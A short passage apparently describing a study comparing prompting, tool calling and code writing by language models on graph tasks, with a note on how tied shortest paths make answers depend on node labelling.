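*Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* compares direct prompting, tool calling and code writing on citation, web, shopping and social networks. It also deletes edges and shortens the text attached to nodes to test which information the models use. Deleting an edge changes the graph, so a different answer after a deletion is not a failure of permutation invariance.

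Even a correct program's answer may depend on how the nodes are numbered when several answers are equally good. In a ring of four nodes, two shortest paths join opposite nodes, and a program may return whichever it finds first. Relabelling the nodes can change that choice. The tester should compare path lengths or accept either path.
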